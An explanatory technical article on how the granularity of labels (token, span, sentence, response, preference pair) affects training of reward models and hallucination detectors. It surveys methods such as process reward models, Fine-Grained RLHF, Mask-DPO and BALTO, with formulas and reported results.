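# Token-level and response-level labels for training reward models and detectors

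## What the labels say and what is trained on them

Reward models and detectors evaluate text written by language models. A reward model scores the quality of an output, and developers use the score to pick the best of several outputs or to train the language model further. A detector flags text that is false, unsafe or otherwise faulty. Both learn from outputs that people or other models have labelled. A label may apply to a response of several pages or to a single year mentioned in it, and the size of the labelled unit is called the label's granularity. Granularity affects what the labels cost, how far annotators agree on them, what a reward model or detector can learn from them, and how reliable it remains when another system is trained against it.

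Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model produces its answer one token at a time.

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, the language model, called the policy at this stage, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole response usually counts as one action and receives one reward.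 For mathematics and code, a program that checks the final answer or runs tests can often replace the learned reward model.

### One wrong date, five labels

Suppose a model answers a question with "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. It joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. Egypt nationalized it in 1965." The year in the last sentence should be 1956, and the rest is right. Suppose too that the tokenizer splits 1965 into "19" and "65". Here is how five kinds of label would treat this mistake.

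| Kind of label | What goes into the dataset |
|---|---|
| Token | 1 for "19" and "65", 0 for every other token |
| Span | the characters "1965", marked as a factual error |
| Sentence | correct, correct, wrong |
| Response | fail |
| Preference pair | a second answer, which gives 1956, beats this one |

Token labels usually start as span labels. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had several models quote the hallucinated fragments of an answer, meaning those that are false or that the given source does not support. A program then labelled each token 1 if it overlapped a quoted fragment, even partly, and 0 otherwise. To turn token scores back into readable text, they keep the tokens that score above a threshold and join neighbouring ones into spans.

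The copying is a little imprecise. In the Suez answer, "19" receives the label 1, although the correct year begins with the same two digits. An annotator could also reasonably have marked "in 1965" or the whole sentence, which would have given the label 1 to many tokens that aren't wrong.

A response label doesn't show where an error is. A preference pair also leaves out whether either answer contains an error, and records only which one the annotator preferred. If the second answer had also given 1965 and had dated the opening of the canal to 1769, the annotator would have preferred the first, and the dataset would record an answer with a false date as the winner. The scores a reward model learns from such pairs are also relative. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the predicted preferences.

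### Four units that are easy to confuse

"Token-level" can describe the unit that an annotator judges, the unit used in the training loss, the unit that the finished model scores, or the point in the text where the reward is given. These choices are separate, so a system can be token-level in one and response-level in another.

In an ordinary preference reward model they all coincide at the whole response. The annotator compares two responses. The loss for a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ is

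L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

so it shrinks as the score r of the chosen response pulls ahead. The model reads that score off at the last token, and the policy gets its reward there.

The same network also computes a number at every earlier token, but the loss does not train those numbers to mean anything. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether they are meaningful anyway. He trained standard reward models from seven base models and used them to predict which of two responses was better from only the first half of each. The predictions were right between 48% and 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With complete responses, the same models were right between 84% and 94% of the time.

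An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from a label on whether the whole solution, or just its final answer, is right. The design goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict that mark after every token. With T tokens in the solution, pₜ for the predicted probability of success at token t, and r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss in Lambert's notation is roughly

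L = −(1/T) Σₜ [ r log pₜ + (1 − r) log(1 − pₜ) ].

Here each response has one label, but the loss and scores are computed at every token. Cobbe and colleagues compared this with a version that predicts only at the end of the response. The token-level version learned more slowly at first but ended up performing better, while the other soon began to overfit. The researchers guessed that the extra predictions push the model to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorizing answers.

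A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Write yᵢ for the label on step i and qᵢ for the model's probability that the step is correct, and the loss becomes

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) ].

Apart from the averaging, the only difference from the ORM is the subscript on y, which r lacks. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formalizes the connection by defining a PRM as a function that divides an output into segments and gives each a reward. An ORM is then the trivial case with a single segment.

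The label yᵢ means different things in different papers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step as positive, neutral or negative and stop at the first negative one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), who introduced the terms ORM and PRM in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark only the first major mistake. A program then labeled all earlier steps correct and the mistaken step and all later ones incorrect, which turned judgments on 1,560 solutions into 9,856 step labels. A step with correct arithmetic is therefore labeled incorrect if it follows a major mistake.

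Other step labels measure value, the chance that a solution will succeed from that step on, rather than correctness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of label. To estimate value, *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model finish the solution eight times from each step and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. A correct step can have a low value if it doesn't help reach the answer. Two PRMs with the same architecture and loss can therefore score the same step differently without either malfunctioning, if one was trained on correctness labels and the other on value labels.

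Detectors involve the same choices. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a language model with web search to label names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers as supported or unsupported. From these labels they trained probes, which are small detectors that read a language model's internal activations. Each token takes the label of its entity, and tokens outside any entity take 0. They too saw that the copying is crude: in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Their loss therefore blends two parts,

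L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s),

where BCE is the same cross-entropy as in the two formulas above, pᵢ is now the predicted probability that token i belongs to a hallucinated entity, s runs over the marked entities, and wᵢ is 10 for a token inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, every token of a false date has to score high. By the end one of them is enough, and the probe is free to settle on the digits that matter.

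Where to assign the reward is another separate decision. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected error spans from people, trained reward models on sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers, and assigned each reward to the last token of its segment.

| System | Annotator judges | Loss runs over | Model scores | Score takes effect |
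|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | two whole responses | pairs of responses | the response | at the end of the response |
| Cobbe and colleagues | the final answer | every token | every token | in choosing among finished solutions |
| Lightman and colleagues (PRM) | steps up to the first error | those steps | every step | in choosing among finished solutions |
| Wu and colleagues | error spans and missing information | sub-sentences, sentences, responses | the same segments | at the end of each segment |
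| Obeso and colleagues | entities | tokens, then the top token of each entity | every token | while the model is writing |

A model trained only on response labels can thus score individual tokens. Early evidence is mixed on whether those scores locate the error. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with labels on individual steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on, but they warned that this might be specific to their dataset of grade-school problems.

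Nikulkov added two terms to the preference loss, one pulling each intermediate score towards the final score and the other pulling neighbouring scores together. This raised accuracy on half-responses to as much as 88.9% without new labels. When a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number and then partly recovered. But on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in mathematical solutions, his method averaged 44.9, against 78.3 for a process reward model trained with step labels. That model had 72 billion parameters and his had 8 billion, so the labels explain only part of the gap, and how much is unknown.

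### From many scores to one

Anyone who wants to choose among whole responses with a model that scores pieces needs an aggregation rule. The common case is best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. For a response of n steps with probabilities of correctness q₁ to qₙ, the usual rules are:

- product: S = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ
- minimum: S = min qᵢ
- mean: S = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ
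- maximum, for detectors, where a high token score pₜ signals an error: S = max pₜ
- sum: S = Σᵢ rᵢ, where rᵢ is whatever reward step i earned

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities to get the model's probability that every step is correct. Chen and colleagues also use this product for unfinished solutions, so that a search can compare partial attempts. Obeso and colleagues take the maximum over the tokens of an entity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as a sum. If the terms are probabilities of error, the sum is the expected number of errors.

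The choice can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose response A has four steps with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98, and response B has twenty steps with probability 0.97 each.

| Rule | A | B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.553 | 0.544 | A, barely |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.97 | B |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.97 | B |
| Highest probability of error | 0.40 | 0.03 | B |
| Sum of probabilities of error | 0.48 | 0.60 | A |

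B loses under the product and the sum because it is long, and each extra step adds a little risk. The mean has the opposite weakness, because a response with nineteen perfect steps and one that is certainly wrong still gets 0.95. The choice may make little difference in practice. When Lightman and colleagues picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, the product solved 78.2% of the problems and the minimum 77.6%, and they noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps.

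Other rules pool several responses. *SCAN* (2025) takes the lowest step score from each response, adds these scores up across responses that reach the same final answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. This did better than picking the response with the highest minimum, but it works only where answers can match exactly.

### Fifty sentences

A label saying that a response contains an error doesn't show how many sentences are wrong or which ones. As a rough example, suppose a response has 50 sentences, each wrong with probability 0.04, and that errors are independent and labels are free of noise. On average two sentences are wrong, and the probability that the response is labeled as containing an error is 1 − 0.96^50 = 0.87.

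In information theory, a yes-or-no label carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely. If the probability of a yes is p, the label carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The response label has a 0.87 probability of being a yes, so it carries H(0.87), or about 0.56 bits. The 50 sentence labels each have a 0.04 probability of being a yes, so together they carry 50 × H(0.04), or about 12.1 bits, about 22 times as much.

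A verdict that the response contains an error somewhere barely raises the chance that any given sentence is wrong, from 4% to 0.04 / 0.87, or 4.6%. A verdict that the response has no errors is far more useful, since it clears all fifty sentences, but it comes up only 13% of the time. An annotator who stops at the first error reads about 22 sentences on average and supplies about 5.3 bits.

How much information a response label carries depends mostly on the length of the response. At 17 sentences, the chance of an error is close to 50%, so the response label carries its maximum of one bit, compared with 4.1 bits for the sentence labels. At 200 sentences, almost every response contains an error, so the response label carries about 0.004 bits.

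Both assumptions favour the sentence labels. Real errors cluster, because an early false premise makes the sentences that build on it wrong too, so their labels are partly redundant. At the same average error rate, clustering also leaves more responses free of errors, which in this example makes the response label more informative. Annotators also make mistakes. If an annotator gets each judgment wrong 5% of the time, the information in the sentence labels falls from 12.1 to 6.8 bits, and in the response label from 0.56 to 0.36. More than half of the sentences this annotator marks as wrong are fine, because only two of the 50 sentences are bad. The bits measure only information about where the errors are, not whether the response answered the question or what the labels cost.

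### Three views

One way to address these numbers is to mark where the error occurs. The annotator has often already found the error to judge the response, and on this view it is wasteful to discard its location and train the model to find errors without it.

Other researchers prefer to judge the whole response, because what people want from an answer sometimes depends on the response as a whole rather than its individual parts. Annotators also can't mark the location of something a response leaves out. In addition, a program that checks final answers can produce outcome labels in any quantity.

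A third group collects labels on whole responses and derives local signals from them through the loss or the form of the model. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, ImplicitPRM, which expresses the outcome reward as a ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to the text. This ratio can be split into contributions from each step, so the method can score steps without step labels.

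The three camps disagree about whether the extra information in finer labels is worth the cost of annotation, given how often annotators disagree, and about whether a model with enough response-level labels can learn for itself which parts of a response the labels reflect. They also disagree about whether local scores stay accurate on longer texts and unfamiliar subjects, and about what a policy learns to do when it trains against those scores. The answers may depend on the use. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting among finished solutions to multi-step problems, but that the advantage is much less clear when the scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

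## The case for marking where the error is

One reason to mark where an error is is that usually only a small part of a faulty answer is wrong. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied documents and checked the answers token by token. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%. Yet when they sampled eight answers to each question, 94.7% of these groups contained at least one answer with a hallucination.

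Now suppose a model trains on response labels with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and turns the reward rᵢ of each into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation),

which it applies to every token of the response. Leaving out some scaling, the update from one response is

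Aᵢ × ( Σ over wrong tokens of ∇ log π(yₜ) + Σ over all other tokens of ∇ log π(yₜ) ),

where ∇ log π(yₜ) is the change to the model's parameters that makes token yₜ more likely. If a response of 400 tokens has 11 wrong ones and a negative advantage, the update pushes down the other 389 as well.

Some of this unfair penalty cancels out over many samples, because the same correct phrases also appear in responses with a positive advantage. The rest is noise, and the fewer wrong tokens there are, the more responses the algorithm has to sample before their effect stands out from it. Labeling the 11 wrong tokens makes most of that sampling unnecessary.

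Local labels can also separate different faults in the same answer. A long answer can be false in one place, off topic in another and repetitive in a third, and a single preference combines all of these into one choice. A marked span with a named fault is also close to an instruction for fixing it. If "1965" in the Suez answer is marked "factual error", an editor knows what to correct, but if the whole answer is marked "fail", the editor still has to find the error.

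### Three error types, three densities

Wu and colleagues built these ideas into RLHF in 2023 and called the result Fine-Grained RLHF. Their main experiment used questions that need an answer of several sentences, together with Wikipedia passages that contain the information. A small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers after training on 1,000 examples. Workers then marked three types of error, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each:

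- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, scored for each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas, semicolons or full stops)
- false or unverifiable facts, scored for each sentence
- missing information, scored once for the whole answer

The first two models give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. The third gives a score on a continuous scale. The reward for token t adds them up:

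rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tₖⱼ] wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log( P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ) ).

Here k runs over the three error types and j over the segments for that type. Tₖⱼ is the position of a segment's last token, and the indicator 1[…] makes each score count only at that token. Rₖ is the reward model's score and wₖ is its weight. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model P₀ at every token by comparing the probability of the token aₜ, given the text sₜ before it, under the current policy and under P₀.

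The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. If the reward models make no mistakes, the first two sentences of the Suez answer each end with a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The third is relevant but false, so it ends with 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, plus the completeness reward for the whole answer.

The policy learns from these rewards through proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network, the value model V, predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is then a sum of surprises,

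Aₜ = Σ over t′ ≥ t of (γλ)^(t′−t) [ rₜ′ + γV(sₜ′₊₁) − V(sₜ′) ],

where the bracket is positive if things went better than V predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. The factor (γλ)^(t′−t) shrinks with distance, so a surprise counts most for the tokens just before it. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the value chosen for the fine-grained version, a surprise loses half its weight about 14 tokens back. A bad score at the end of a false sentence therefore falls mainly on that sentence.

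Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF, which used the same workers' choices between whole answers, made in about the same time per question. Annotators preferred the overall quality of the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary model's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. If they judged the same 200 test questions as in the rest of the human evaluation, that is 61 wins against 49, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for completeness, where the fine-grained model won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%.

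The ordinary RLHF model was trained on judgments of overall quality, so even a tie on that measure would be some evidence for fine-grained labels. Annotators found fewer false statements and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages in the fine-grained model's answers. Ordinary RLHF also reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance and repetition worse than before training, a tradeoff that a single preference label can hide.

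The researchers then removed one reward model at a time. In the results below, relevance and factuality are the shares of segments that the matching reward model passes, and completeness is the third model's average score.

| Reward models in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
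| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, it answered directly without using the passages and hallucinated a lot. Without the completeness model, its answers were short and accurate but left things out. Each model therefore discourages a behavior that the other two would encourage.

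They also give the developer weights to adjust. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length on the test set from 110 to 75 and lowered the factuality score from 0.860 to 0.760. But someone has to choose the weights, whereas a person comparing two whole answers makes that trade-off implicitly.

### Density or categories

None of this evidence isolates the effect of granularity. Fine-Grained RLHF differs from ordinary RLHF both in how often it gives a reward and in how many kinds of error it covers. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a model trained on the same three criteria, each scored once at the end of the answer, as one of them already is. If that model did just as well, the improvement would come from using three criteria instead of one. The ablation can't replace this comparison because it removes whole categories without changing how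 often the others are scored.

Wu and colleagues also report that their completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, against 57.2% for the model of overall preference. They take this as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous than judgments about one type of error. They may be right, but the two figures come from different tests. The preference model learned from 14,981 pairs that people had compared directly, while a program built the completeness model's 6,821 pairs. Workers had rewritten each faulty answer into a corrected one, and the program ranked new answers by how closely the passage sentences they drew on matched those behind the correction. Such a formula may be easier to learn than human taste. Both models also score whole answers and differ in the breadth of the question they address, so the gap between them is not evidence about the size of the labelled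 unit.

The paper's other experiment comes closer to a clean test. The task was to continue web text that tends to provoke toxic language, and the only fault was toxicity, as scored from 0 to 1 by an existing classifier called Perspective. The holistic reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. The fine-grained reward for a sentence was the drop in the score when that sentence joined the text:

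Rⱼ = toxicity(y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − toxicity(y₁ … yⱼ).

The sentence rewards add up to the holistic reward plus a constant, because every term except the first and last cancels, so the two differ only in timing. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. That score averaged 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training on the holistic reward and 0.081 after training on the sentence rewards.

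Two details weaken the comparison a little. First, the researchers tuned each version separately and chose a drift penalty of β = 0.3 for the holistic reward and 0.1 for the fine-grained one. A lower penalty tends to allow lower toxicity but make the text less fluent. The fine-grained version's text was also more fluent by their measure, however, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Second, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, or only a few sentences. The experiment supports putting the reward where the fault is, which a developer can sometimes do with a classifier of whole texts, as the researchers did here, without anyone marking spans.

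Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, ran a similar test on factual questions. Their method scores each sentence by how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia, from −0.2 for never to +0.1 for 20 times or more. This score is a crude guide to truth. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those in the top group were correct, but so were 24% of those with a count of zero. A second reward, for the right final answer, keeps the crude score from misdirecting training.

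In one variant they averaged the sentence scores into a single score for the response, keeping the information and throwing away its location. Mean accuracy over five benchmarks, for a model with 3 billion parameters, works out as follows:

| Reward in training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer and format only | 32.6% |
| Plus sentence scores, averaged over the response | 35.5% |
| Plus sentence scores, each on its own sentence | 37.7% |

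A little over half of the gain remains after the scores are averaged, and the rest comes from their placement. Averaging lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, most of all on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where it fell from 46.8% to 41.7%. The experiment used one small model and mechanical labels, but of these experiments it most cleanly separates the effect of placement from the rest of the gain, and it suggests that both are real.

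### Sparing the correct sentences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Write ρ(s) for the logarithm of how much more likely sentence s has become under the policy than under the starting model, given the text before it. The loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ is

L = −log σ( β Σ over s in y⁺ of ρ(s) − β Σ over s in y⁻ of ρ(s) ).

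DPO's sums include every sentence, so DPO encourages the false sentences of the preferred response and discourages the true sentences of the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes those sentences, keeping only the true sentences of y⁺ in the first sum and only the false sentences of y⁻ in the second. If the preferred response has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected response has five of each, Mask-DPO removes the seven of twenty sentences that DPO would push the wrong way.

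Gu and colleagues got the labels by sampling several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and running ANAH-v2, a hallucination annotator, on every sentence. They used the answer with the largest share of correct sentences as the preferred one and the answer with the smallest share as the rejected one. They then trained with and without the mask and tested on 177 questions about new topics.

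| Model | Score from ANAH-v2 | Score from FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| DPO | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 |

Both scores are the percentage of statements that are correct. By ANAH-v2's count, the masked version produced fewer wrong sentences than ordinary DPO (161 against 206) and more correct ones (548 against 447), as expected if masking avoids penalizing correct text.

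The 9-point gain should be discounted because the annotator that labelled the training data also graded the test. With FactScore, a separate evaluator, the gain is 2 points. Both versions used the sentence labels to choose their pairs, so the comparison measures only what the labels add when used in the loss. It doesn't show how Mask-DPO would compare with training on pairs chosen by people who had judged whole answers.

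On biographies, which were not in the training data, Mask-DPO cut false statements from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but true ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, an unmasked form of DPO that Gu and colleagues ran for comparison, kept 15.9 true statements and reached nearly the same percentage of true statements (38.0, against 39.4 for Mask-DPO). Masking removes the direct penalty on true sentences in the rejected answer, but a model can still learn that saying less is safer.

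The method in *BALTO* deals with this problem directly. A language model extracts the factual claims from a response, checks them against the source document and, where a claim is wrong, narrows the fault down to the fewest tokens it can. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" might get the penalty. With N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

- −1 for each wrong token
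- N⁻ / N⁺ for each supported token
- 0 for everything else.

Li and colleagues balance penalties for wrong tokens with bonuses for supported ones so that the total is zero. In a response with 10 wrong tokens and 200 supported ones, if each wrong token gets −1, each supported token gets +0.05. They argue that penalties alone teach a model to write less, while a fixed bonus for every supported token teaches it to pad its answers with safe facts. For the same reason, a response without hallucinations gets an advantage of zero. In tests of two models on three benchmarks, their method scored highest on faithfulness to the source in all six combinations, ahead of the best rival by 3.1 points on average.

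Gains like these don't always replicate. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. One of them, FactAlign, adds a sentence-level term to a response-level loss. Its published gain was 24.8 points on a combined measure of precision and recall. The reproduction lost 2.6 points, but it left out the general-domain part of the training data, and FactAlign's developers had also found no gain without that part. The model the developers released did improve on its base model, by 2.7 points. This suggests the data mattered at least as much as the sentence labels.

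Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train the same 8-billion-parameter model and graded the results in the same way. None improved substantially on the untrained model. With FactAlign, 34.3% of the model's claims in biographies were correct, against 35.1% without training. FLAME, which ranks whole responses and uses ordinary DPO, didn't help either, so the result doesn't favor response-level labels over finer-grained ones. The training runs were shorter than the original ones, and each method was run only once. Mask-DPO and BALTO were not among the five and have yet to pass a test of this kind.

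### Turning marks into edits

A marked span can also guide a rewrite. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked annotators to read long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and highlight what they liked and disliked. The answers responded to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. For each highlight, the annotators ticked reasons from a list, such as "it's too wordy" or a claim credited to the wrong source. They marked about 4.7 disliked spans per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. Marking the spans added little to the time they needed to choose between two answers.

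The same Llama model then revised its answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right. This produced a chain of versions a⁰, a¹, a², …, a*, where a⁰ is the original and a* is the version with every disliked span revised. Each two neighbouring versions form a preference pair, with the later one preferred. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 such pairs.

These pairs are response-level labels in form, but the data also contains the error's location. The text before an edit is the same in both versions and has the same context, so its contributions to the DPO formula cancel exactly. Contributions from the text after the edit nearly cancel. Most of what remains comes from the edit itself, so DPO largely avoids penalizing the correct passages around it, even without a mask.

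To compare training data, CH-Wang and colleagues had four people make 263 comparisons between answers to 40 new prompts, then converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The intervals below are for the difference between each model's rating and the top model's.

| Training pairs | Human Elo | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 | 1634 | |
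| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Original against full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Original against first edit only | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Two ordinary answers, ranked by a person | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |

The 169-point lead over ordinary preference pairs means people would choose the stepwise model's answer about 73% of the time. The interval only just excludes zero, but the gap was larger with an automatic judge, which made 2,898 comparisons. The 22-point lead over full rewrites corresponds to 53% and was not statistically significant with either kind of judge. Cutting the number of stepwise pairs to 277 also made little difference. So there's good evidence that rewriting marked answers helps, but hardly any that splitting the rewrite into steps does.

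It is harder to say how much of the large gain comes from the spans. Full rewrites and stepwise edits both use all of the span labels, so their near-tie doesn't show how much the labels help. The model trained on ordinary pairs differs from the others in several ways. It started from the original Llama, while the others had first trained on the finished rewrites, and it used a different loss. The head start probably mattered little by itself, because training on the rewrites alone gave a rating of 1377, no better than the original. A bigger limitation is that no version of the model was trained on rewrites made without human marks. Rewrites from a model told only to improve its answer might have produced some of the same benefit, and that part would be due to revision rather than to the annotators' marks.

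DPO also sometimes broke down completely on the stepwise pairs, and the researchers got their best results on edited pairs with APO-down, a related loss. The same cancellation that concentrates training on the edit may be partly responsible. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can keep falling while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. When the two texts are almost identical, making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The intermediate versions may also be poor examples. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that a half-edited answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose, in which case training favors a version that is worse than the one before.

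## The case for judging the whole response

A half-edited answer can be inconsistent even if each of its sentences is fine. Researchers who prefer response-level labels start from cases like this.

### Faults without a location

Omissions are the clearest case for judging the whole response. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the answer describes both accurately but leaves out a dangerous interaction. Every sentence is true, so an annotator has no false statement to mark. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when designing their span labels, and they let workers attach "missing information" only to the whole answer. Workers also marked the sentences in the Wikipedia passages that the answer should have used. That works only if the annotator has a source containing the missing content, and most prompts come without one.

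An answer can also mislead through emphasis. A review of an investment fund could spend nine accurate sentences on its one good year and half a sentence on the losses since. Harmful content poses a similar problem. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that labelling single tokens as harmful is subjective because the harm often depends on distant context. They compared two detectors trained on token labels with human marks on 300 responses. Both detectors tended to interrupt a response before the harmful part began, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreaction to keywords. But they chose responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate, so the result is evidence against those detectors but doesn't show that harm has no specific location.

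False relations between real things are harder to classify. Take the sentence "Gamal Abdel Nasser built the Suez Canal, and Ferdinand de Lesseps nationalized it." Both men are real and both events happened, but the sentence swaps who did what. An annotator could mark the names, the verbs or the whole sentence. Obeso and colleagues, who label entities, acknowledge that many factual errors, like this one, contain no single hallucinated entity. Their annotation model sometimes marks a phrase or clause instead, which they say blurs the meaning of "entity". This is more a problem for very small units than for local labels in general, since the false sentence is still easy to find. Omissions and misleading emphasis make a stronger case for judging the whole response.

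### A decision that someone has to make anyway

A user decides whether to rely on an answer, and a developer decides whether to show it or accept a piece of code. A response-level label records that decision directly. Local scores must first be combined, and the choice of aggregation rule can reverse the ranking of two responses. Counting marked spans also ignores how much each error matters, so a wrong middle name counts the same as a wrong dose.

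Obeso and colleagues had to turn token scores into a decision about the whole response when they used their token probes to decide whether a model should answer at all. The system stopped and answered "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. Without the threshold, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised that share, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. A detector trained on whole answers might have done no better, but it would have been trained on the decision it was used for.

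For mathematics and code, a program can check whether the whole response is correct. A failed test shows that the code is wrong but not which line to change, and often several different changes would fix it. Few tasks have a comparable program for checking each step, which is one reason DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did not use step rewards to train its R1 reasoning model.

Whole-response checks can also be faster when a language model does the checking. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a model look for factual errors in a whole response in one pass. This was two to four times as fast as extracting each claim and checking it separately.

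### What the unit assumes

Someone has to decide what annotators should mark before they can start. Wu and colleagues told workers they didn't have to check a span for false statements if they had already marked it irrelevant, so text with both faults could get only one label. They also concede that choosing error types and unit sizes for a new task takes a lot of manual work. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated if their annotation model finds too little evidence to decide, so an obscure but real name can get the same label as an invented one.

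Many fact-checking tools judge a text claim by claim, but the claims they extract aren't stable either. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore, a tool that extracts checkable claims from a text and searches the web for evidence on each. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims.

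A reward that counts claims can also credit an irrelevant true claim as much as one that answers the question. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of the biographies written by a model trained on this kind of reward. Their other models that wrote at length had similar or higher rates, up to 46%, so the reward allows filler but doesn't seem to have caused it here.

Response-level labels don't escape this problem. Someone still has to decide what makes a response fail, and the decision can matter just as much.

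### No reward if there is one error

Chen and colleagues reward a response only if a checker finds no factual error anywhere in it. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or binary RAR, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers collect real user prompts that call for facts and store up to ten relevant web pages for each.
2. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
3. For each response, a search program picks the eight most relevant excerpts from the stored pages.
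4. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the response and the excerpts together and looks for contradictions.
5. The response gets 0 if there is a contradiction and 1 otherwise, and GRPO updates the policy.

The response "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1. A penalty for diverging from the original model keeps the policy from giving that response to every prompt.

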